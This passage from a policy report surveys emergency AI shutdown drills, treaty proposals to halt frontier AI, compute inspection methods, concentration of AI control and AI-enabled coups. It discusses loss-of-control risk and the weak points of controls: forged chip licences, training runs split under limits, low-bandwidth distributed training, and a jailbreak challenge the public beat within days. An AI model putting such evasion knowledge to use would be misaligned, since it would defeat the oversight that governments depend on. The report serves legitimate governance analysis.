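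The United Nations includes nearly every state, and in August 2025 its General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments could use the Dialogue for informal talks on draft agreements, and that the Panel could review how well states had tried to prevent a crisis. They also suggest that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border incidents. They don't expect the UN to manage an emergency itself, because it works by consensus and cannot overrule powerful states. Trump's opposition to global rules makes a stronger UN role even less likely.

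Governments would depend on the AI companies. In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. About a dozen companies eventually published frameworks, though several signatories missed the deadline. California now requires such frameworks from the largest developers.

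The commitments offered little in an emergency because they were voluntary and set up no procedure for warning governments. Companies were to share sensitive details with trusted parties such as their home governments, which in most cases meant the US government. RAND later found that the industry's frameworks had no clear thresholds for an emergency response, which suggests that the commitments did not lead to a working plan.

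### Drills

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an essay by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes an international system for emergency shutdowns with regular practice. Every six months, all advanced AI services would shut down for five minutes, and anyone who failed to take part would face penalties. ControlAI takes the idea from the Moscow–Washington hotline, whose operators exchange test messages every hour.

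A drill that stopped service for ten minutes a year would cause little disruption and uncover problems that no document can. A hospital might discover that its booking system stops without the model, or a cloud provider might discover that its emergency contact has left the company. Outsiders could easily see whether a public service had stopped responding, but not whether a developer had stopped the models it uses only internally. A drill with willing companies would also provide no practice in finding stolen copies.

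Many organisations now use AI to defend their computers, so if a worldwide shutdown drill were announced in advance, attackers would know when those defences would be down. The organisers could exempt defensive systems or stagger the drill by region, but either change would make it less like a real emergency shutdown.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend table-top exercises, in which officials and company staff work through an invented crisis without switching anything off. These are cheaper than a real shutdown, and they practise recognising an incident and telling others about it, the steps that failed most often in the summer. An exercise could start with a few ambiguous logs in one country and measure how long it takes for a cloud provider in another to receive a request it can lawfully carry out. A real five-minute shutdown would then be worth trying with a single service and its largest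 customers before anyone attempted it worldwide. ControlAI does not specify who would order the worldwide shutdown or who would punish those who ignored the order.

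## Treaty proposals for a joint halt of frontier AI

A halt would keep developers from building more capable AI systems, while an incident channel helps governments respond to a system that has already gone wrong. The most detailed plan for a halt is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published it in November as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

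Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues believe that if developers built it with present methods, they would probably lose control of it, and that humanity might not survive. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, which might have to last for decades. In a conference version published in July 2026, they keep the same main limits and cite a public statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

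### What the MIRI draft bans and allows

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a trillion trillion). Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, and anything smaller would not. Developers could add up to 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that existed before the treaty.

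These limits are well below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than the compute used to train it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so they limit compute instead, with a wide safety margin.

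To get permission to train a model, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing involved. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the training in writing, on site, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. Permission would be required above a fairly low amount of computing, which 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, could reach in about a week. A university in Brazil might therefore need the consent of two foreign governments to train a fairly modest model.

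People could keep using existing AI services, and specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars or medicine, could get exemptions even above the main limit. This makes a halt less disruptive, but it also means that a halt does not replace an emergency shutdown. A halt that began the day before the break-ins of summer 2026 would not have prevented them, because the models already existed and could have stayed in use. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments would have to control inference as well, with more invasive measures than the draft contains.

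The draft also restricts research, because better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with less computing power. States would ban or supervise work on general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. The closest precedent is American law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

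### Gathering the chips

Limits on training are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. The draft would require states to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, though a well-funded university laboratory might.

Owners would keep their chips. The owner of a large data centre could leave it where it is and admit inspectors, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. States would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until somebody certified its destruction.

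Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the training limits, and how soon after the treaty took effect the authorities should have registered them:

| H100 chips or equivalent | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
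| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

The last line conflicts with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to find and gather every covered cluster. A government still searching in good faith for clusters of 20 or 30 chips after six months would be in breach.

The biggest data centres are easy to find because of their size, heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. To find the smaller sites, police and inspectors would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, informants and sting operations. Smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records alone would miss many chips.

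New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Over time, nearly all the world's AI computing would be at monitored sites, so critics worry that the plan could create a monopoly.

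### Who decides, and what happens to violators

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and keep the limits up to date, subject to a veto by either country. Its director-general could change a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could also amend the treaty by itself. Other member states could make suggestions, which the council could reject.

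A state that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation, due within five days, and then for an inspection. Inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours and could make up to 20 such visits a year in any one country. But the council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so on a plain reading the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could presumably also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. The two powers would have to rely on their own intelligence services to watch each other, as the draft expects.

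The penalties begin with trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb the site. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet worm, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These attacks are evidence that powerful states will use such measures, but no treaty authorised them, so they are weaker evidence that other states would agree to them in writing.

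One definition broadens this power by presuming that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. If a company secretly trained a translation model slightly above the limits, its country could face measures meant for a threat to all humanity. The response would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacking state would judge this first and the council would review that judgement afterwards.

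### The stages and the off switch

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the whole text at once. They sketch six stages as one possible route:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance.
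3. They negotiate limits and test methods of inspection.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on safety, unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence, carefully.

The incident channel of September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but neither government has announced that it will send yearly reports or give notice of training runs.

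The first three stages would put in place most of what a halt requires before anyone had to decide whether to call one. Leaders who later wanted a halt would know where the chips were and would have trained inspectors and a treaty text ready to sign. The draft also mentions equipment that would let the council disable chips remotely if nobody could verify how they were being used. In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, so that each could permanently shut off the other's chips, but they left this idea out of the treaty text. Controls that could withstand a hostile government would take an estimated two to five years to develop, so for now a halt would depend on inspectors visiting data centres in person.

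### Three other plans

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would stop only models that fail a safety assessment. Models trained with more than a set amount of compute would need an assessment. National AI safety institutes would test these models during development, and if an institute found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would apply to civilian and military models, and Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential.

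They let the institutes set the compute threshold. Earlier proposals for international agreements put it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range.

A conditional treaty would restrict AI development much less than MIRI's halt, because work would continue until someone found a reason to stop it. But the tests are not yet good enough to support such a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's statement that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. An institute may also get the fullest access only to models from its own country. American officials would then judge American models, and other countries would have to accept their verdict.

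*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" plan in which chips would enforce a limit on training compute. It mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible first ceiling for a training run. One of the plan's mechanisms is a licence that lets a chip perform a fixed number of calculations. When the chip has used them up, it stops or slows down until an authority issues a new licence, so the authority can impose a pause by refusing renewals. This mechanism works without an internet connection.

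Manufacturers could add such licences to existing chips within about a year through a firmware update, but a well-equipped opponent might forge them. Sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor to monitor it would be more secure, but would take several years of research. Developers could also divide a large training run into pieces that each stay under the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge all these weaknesses.

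The plan is narrower than MIRI's because it does not ban research. Instead, an expert panel would keep lowering the ceiling as training methods improved. The plan is meant to apply worldwide, and export controls and production quotas would limit what anyone outside the system could buy.

The third plan needs no treaty, and any state with the means can take part. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers can deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would begin with spying and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres.

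MIRI's draft also has sabotage as its final means of enforcement, but governments would know from a published limit what might provoke an attack, and inspectors could confirm that a suspicious building was harmless. With deterrence alone, each government has to guess how advanced a rival's project is and how much progress the rival will tolerate. A mistaken guess could start a war between nuclear powers. Deterrence also depends on a believable threat of sabotage. In a reply to critics of its own treaty, MIRI warns that states may join the race if they are not certain they can stop a rival's project. States seem at least as likely to do so without a treaty.

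### How inspectors would check the chips

Inspectors could fairly easily confirm that chips are idle. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full power draw roughly seven megawatts and give off as much heat. Inspectors could read the power meters, then leave cameras and seals to show whether anyone had switched the machines back on. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

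If the chips are running, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, whereas chips running inference to answer users' questions exchange far less. Inspectors could require slow connections between groups of chips, which would leave ordinary services working but make large-scale training impractical. This method is becoming less reliable. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced comparable models.

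Inspectors could also have the operator declare what its chips had computed, then rerun a sample of the calculations to check the results. They would need a record that the operator cannot falsify. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting this record at the link between a data centre's machines and the outside world, so that nobody has to inspect every chip. If no method gave enough assurance, the MIRI draft would require the operator to switch the chips off.

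Telling permitted inference from forbidden inference is harder still. Someone could use an existing model to invent better training methods, and power readings would not distinguish this from helping a student with homework. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledged that separating benign AI activities from dangerous ones is difficult. When he and his colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Leading developers now use their models for a growing share of AI research, so inspectors would face the problem from the first day of a halt.

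*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would screen every request and answer for signs of banned research. Because inference needs relatively few chips, the screening would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. All these methods work only on chips the inspectors know about, so they would miss a secret data centre.

### What inspection would expose

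The checks would give inspectors access to much private information. To get permission for a training run, a developer would have to show its code and data, which could include medical records, bank details, trade secrets or classified documents. Software that screened inference would scan what patients, lawyers and officials typed into their AI services. The register of chips would list the location of every important data centre, which would help both inspectors and anyone planning to bomb one.

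The draft offers some protection by having inspectors view data on site, logging what they look at, and barring them from removing storage devices. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. That would make the treaty easier for generals to accept, but it would leave the weakest inspections where a government would be most likely to run a secret project.

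States other than the United States and China have another reason to object. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to those two countries, unfiltered. A French company's declarations would therefore reach the governments of its largest competitors, but the draft would not give France the same information about American or Chinese companies.

### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. Experts would have to agree that the methods would also work on superintelligence. Other conditions are strong controls against misuse and a global development project under international monitoring. The draft contains no test for whether these conditions have been met, so the council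 would decide.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the rules for ending earlier treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None of the treaties specifies conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. The rules mostly cover cases where one state wants to leave before the goal has been reached.

A good test for when to end a halt on frontier AI is difficult to find. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, which would be easy to check. But someone who wanted the halt to continue could stage an incident, and good behaviour under the restrictions would not prove that unrestricted development was safe. Governments could also require a model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes one system for which no tester succeeded on all ten test cases during 3,000 hours of organised attacks. When its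 developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. Once the member states accepted the conditions, the organisation would determine whether they had been met, and the limit on training would rise in steps. If the states could not agree on conditions within five years, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

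This arrangement favours governments that want to resume. An impatient state could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. MIRI's draft favours governments that want to continue the halt, because it has no end date and changing it takes the consent of both council members. Either member could prolong the halt long after most people thought it safe to resume. A government's choice between the two designs will probably depend on whether it is more afraid of resuming too early or too late.

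The plans also differ on early withdrawal. Finke would let a state withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

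The MIRI draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, the state would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military action if it tried to build superintelligence.

Smaller countries might comply with this, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to, because a great power that left in order to build advanced AI would want to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 when it no longer considered the treaty in its interest. In Finke's scenario, members cannot switch off one another's chips, and the main penalty for breaking the agreement is a damaged reputation.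 If either leading power left under those conditions, the other would have little reason to stay, and the halt would probably end within months.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious worry is that somebody will cheat. Scher and colleagues reply that a large secret project needs thousands of chips and many people, any of whom might reveal it. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice when some disappear from public work. This is fairly convincing for a project on the scale of today's frontier training, but less so for a handful of people working on a new method with ordinary computers, who they admit would be hard to detect.

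A government might also break the treaty openly by expelling the inspectors and starting to train. By the figures in the table, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, in about four months. Other states would have that long to persuade or stop it. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would extend the warning to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the services that run on those chips. Their proposal relies instead on good inspections and a willingness to act to make up for the shorter warning.

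States that never sign are another danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before the next country caught up. MIRI proposes keeping chips away from non-members. Members would control nearly all the production of processors and memory, and the chips that non-members already owned would wear out. Members would also get access to supervised computing, while non-members would face trade restrictions. Because China is building its own chip industry, the plan depends on it joining and helping to enforce the embargo.

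Falling compute needs are a more serious problem for the thresholds. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two thirds every year. At that rate, if 16 chips need two years to train a model today, the same chips could train an equally able one in less than three months two years from now, and in about three days five years from now. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters until they reached home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and morally undesirable. Single inventions can speed this up further. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold.

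The long-term success of the halt depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part to verify. A halt that only slowed research might still provide several useful years. But it could not safely last for decades unless governments suppressed ideas that a few people could develop in private.

Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that a halt would forgo the benefits of better AI. They argue that existing models and specialised research would continue, and that no benefit justifies a 10% risk of extinction. Much of the disagreement is about the size of that risk. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, which means the majority gave a lower figure. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably accept it rather than go decades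 without new general-purpose models and the medical discoveries they might have produced.

Finally, the great powers do not want a halt. It would require President Trump, who opposes global rules for AI, to give up an American lead over China that Finke puts at about seven months. According to Finke, even the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who both favoured a slower pace at the World Economic Forum in January, questioned there whether an international agreement was feasible.

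Scher and colleagues agree that the political will is missing. They expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger, and MIRI adds that a near miss or public pressure could change minds quickly. Nobody can test that prediction in advance. The first stages depend much less on the prediction, because even a government that doesn't intend to halt anything has reasons to want to know where the world's AI chips are and to hear about a rival's largest training runs before they begin.

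## How shutdown powers could leave AI in a few hands

A state that could stop everyone else's AI while its own kept running would have a great advantage, even if it had acquired that power for good reasons. People who worry about this often speak of a monopoly on AI, which can mean a monopoly on any of at least four things. A state or company can hold one without the others.

Control over AI can take four forms. The most visible is compute, since whoever has most of the chips and data centres can train larger models and run more copies. The second is ownership of the best models, because the owner decides who may use them and on what terms. The third is the power to stop others, by a legal order or a technical control. The fourth is knowledge of what AI can do, such as knowing before anyone else that a new model can break into hospital networks.

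A company or government can control one part of AI without controlling the others. Anthropic has some of the best models but rents nearly all its compute. The US government owned neither of the models it took offline in June 2026. The Netherlands has no leading frontier developer, yet it could disrupt the world's supply of advanced chips by refusing export licences to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. "Monopoly" is an imprecise word for the risk, since two governments or three companies acting together could do much the same damage as one.

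### Who holds what

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went there and about 10% went to China, including chips that China makes itself. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that China has only three of the 60 largest AI data centres running or under construction. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, counts 32 countries with data centres suited to advanced AI work and more than 150 with none.

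A few companies own most of these chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google alone held about a quarter. Epoch AI puts their combined share at 63% in early 2024, so it rose by eight percentage points in under two years without any shutdown law. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. China had 10% of the world's AI compute within its borders, and smuggling could explain much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that.

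Chipmaking is even more concentrated. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, reports that chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI compute and that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year.

Models are spread somewhat more widely. According to Stanford HAI, American organisations produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, and companies built more than nine in ten of all notable models. Our World in Data noted on 2 December that the seven models with the highest estimated training compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, but about half the models in the underlying database have no estimate, including many of the newest. Anthropic and OpenAI are at the very top. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2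 took the record on Epoch's index of general ability from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

A lead in compute has not kept rivals far behind. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Bogaart and colleagues describe tests in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, compromised six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human help. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A year or two ago an attacker would have needed far more time and skill, or special access to a frontier model.

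### What a concentration index misses

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the firms' squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the American merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If five developers held 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the compute, the index would be 2,250. If shutdowns left only two holders, with 60 and 40 per cent, it would rise to 5,200.

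The five-developer example is close to the truth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI were using in December 2025. Their shares of the combined total were roughly 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10 per cent, which gives an index of about 2,220. An index for all users of AI compute would be lower, because these five probably used less than half of the world's supply. An index by country would be much higher, because the American and Chinese shares of 72 and 10 per cent alone contribute 5,284.

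If a new law let one official order all five developers to stop, the index would still be 2,250, because no developer's share would have changed. The index measures what each party holds but does not measure who can give orders to whom. Even without the law, it would be a poor guide to how concentrated control is, because all five are American companies and the same government could write to each of them on the same evening.

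The index also overlooks the companies that rent compute to AI developers. OpenAI rents its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and any of them could in principle stop supplying it. The United States and China, the two equal members of MIRI's treaty council, would score 5,000, about the same as the 60–40 split, but either could keep a halt in force alone. A table of market shares therefore needs an accompanying list of everyone who could stop the others and anyone who could overrule them.

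### Who learns first

Market shares are even less useful for measuring knowledge. Outsiders know less about the leading models than they used to, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of the training data or how long training took.

On 5 December 2026, for example, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret.

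Others learned of the discovery in stages. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was real and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A bank in Brazil or Indonesia would have had to wait for the public statement and still wouldn't know which of its systems are affected.

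While the methods stay secret, a few companies and governments will know for some weeks or months which algorithms are weak. An intelligence service among them could use that knowledge against countries that don't have it. The secrecy is still easy to defend, because publishing the methods would help criminals before anyone could replace the weak algorithms, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Two firms also made the discovery independently, so neither had a monopoly on it, and a third may be close behind.

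The same imbalance would affect an emergency shutdown, because a government that has not seen the evidence can't propose a narrower measure. MIRI's treaty would make the imbalance worse, since its inspectors would report everything to the US and Chinese governments.

### Exemptions and licences

A power to stop AI in an emergency could create a monopoly over AI in several ways. The most direct is a rule that binds everyone except the state. The EU's AI Act already exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The proposed American AI Kill Switch Act would cover companies that offer their models to others, so it would not apply to a government laboratory without customers.

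Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five countries as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1967, and it obliged them to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. All five still have their weapons. Whether a government would order AI companies to stop and then continue development itself is conjecture, since none has been in that position. Because industry builds nearly all the notable models, a state that tried this would first have to take over a company's staff, chips and model weights.

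Licensing could shut out competitors more quietly. A licence to train or run frontier AI would require audits, security and staff to deal with inspectors, and much of that costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a licence cost $50 million a year, it would add about 0.125% to Anthropic's bill at that rate, but take half the budget of a start-up with $100 million.

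There is some evidence from another industry. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied what happened when the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors. They tended to drop the small ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

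It is unclear how far this applies to AI. The cost of compute already keeps nearly everyone from building frontier models, so requiring a licence to do so might change little. The Kill Switch Act's revenue test would also exempt small companies. The greater risk comes from rules like those in MIRI's draft, which would require permission for fairly modest training runs and so affect universities and small firms that have never competed with OpenAI.

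### Chips gathered in a few countries

Inspectors can watch a few large sites more easily than thousands of small ones, so any plan that relies on monitoring chips tends to concentrate them in fewer places. MIRI's draft would not require countries to send their chips abroad, but a country with only a few small clusters might find it cheaper to rent monitored machines in another country than to build and staff a site for inspectors.

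Commercial pressure already favours concentrating AI in a few hands. In a model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, delaying a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States by a year costs its owner more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime. Companies therefore build where they can get power and permits soonest. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest in the model. Some analysts also want governments to influence where data centres are built. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

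A government does not necessarily control the chips hosted in its country. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish countries where AI firms have their headquarters from countries where the work takes place. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of connection gives a government control by itself.

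A customer in a third country can be worse off when two governments have power over a data centre than when only one does, because either can cut the customer off without the other's agreement. If a Kenyan hospital uses a model in an American-owned data centre in Abu Dhabi, for example, the Emirati authorities could close the building, or the US government could order the company to stop the service. The present concentration of chips is well documented, but the claim that safety rules would make it much worse is a guess about how owners would respond to rules that no country has adopted.

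### Selective shutdowns and uneven restarts

A government that can order a shutdown can also choose whose service to stop, or threaten to stop it. The June order showed that the United States can do this, though there is little sign that the US wanted anything from its allies.

The United States applied clearer pressure in March 2025, when it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. Ukrainian users also lost access to commercial satellite pictures provided through an American government programme. The United States resumed sharing intelligence when Ukraine accepted its ceasefire proposal. The picture service kept running for others, so apart from the technology, this was the same as cutting off access to an AI model. No government is known to have done this with a frontier model, or to have invented an AI emergency as a pretext. A government could invent one, though, because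 outsiders could not check the evidence.

Control can also become concentrated when a shutdown ends, if some users regain access before others. After the June order, selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back while foreign partners were still waiting. That delay lasted several days and did little harm. But if defenders in one country had a leading tool for finding software flaws months before everyone else, they could fix their own systems first, and their intelligence services could study other countries' systems.

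After a long halt, the difference could be much larger. If research kept cutting computing needs by two thirds a year, the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a laboratory that secretly continued for two years would need only a ninth as much computing as its honest rivals to train an equally capable model when the halt ended. The Soviet Union cheated on a similar scale when it joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then expanded its secret programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992.

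Even if nobody cheated, a halt would preserve the ranking of AI developers on the day it began. Our World in Data estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, the highest estimate for any model and 940 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. OpenAI could go on selling Astra, but a newcomer could use only about a thousandth of that compute to build a competitor, and the treaty would ban much of the research that might make up the difference. This advantage follows from the draft's terms, whatever anyone's motives. It is harder to say whether the incumbents would use the halt to entrench themselves, but their customers would at least have time to compare products and switch.

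### The US National Project

MIRI's researchers described the extreme case six months before they published the treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) outlines a "US National Project", a scenario in which the American government takes control of frontier development at home, prevents other countries from advancing, and races to build AI far more capable than human experts. The government might nationalise the developers, back one of them or partner with them. The goal would be a decisive strategic advantage, a military lead so large that the United States could dictate how the rest of the world develops AI. The idea comes from essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and by Dario Amodei. Barnett and Scher consider it far too dangerous.

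They list seven ways it could fail, in roughly the order they might occur:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or rogue states get hold of the technology.
3. The race leads to sabotage or war.
4. Chips or methods fall short of what the project needs.
5. The developers lose control of what they build.
6. Superintelligence doesn't deliver a decisive advantage, for example because other states can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
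7. The project succeeds technically and its government fails. The examples include an authoritarian power grab using the AI.

Barnett and Scher compare this scenario with three others: a halt, the present "light-touch" approach of leaving development to private companies, and one in which states hold one another back by threatening sabotage. "Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

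| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These are judgements by two opponents of the project, who give no numbers to support them. Yet in the last column they rate the halt they favour the same as the approach they want to replace, while expecting a halt to do better on every other risk. They write that centralised control of compute "poses a major risk of authoritarian control", and they leave how governments could centralise it safely as an open research question.

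Export controls, secure model weights and protection for research secrets would help enforce a halt to AI development, but they would also help the United States stay ahead. A national AI project could make a later halt easier, since there would be fewer developers to stop. But a halt might require the people running the project to give up their power, and it is hard to see why they would agree to that.

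### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the power grab more closely in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. People who seize a country have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers who obey and officials who keep the state running. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check by doing these people's work.

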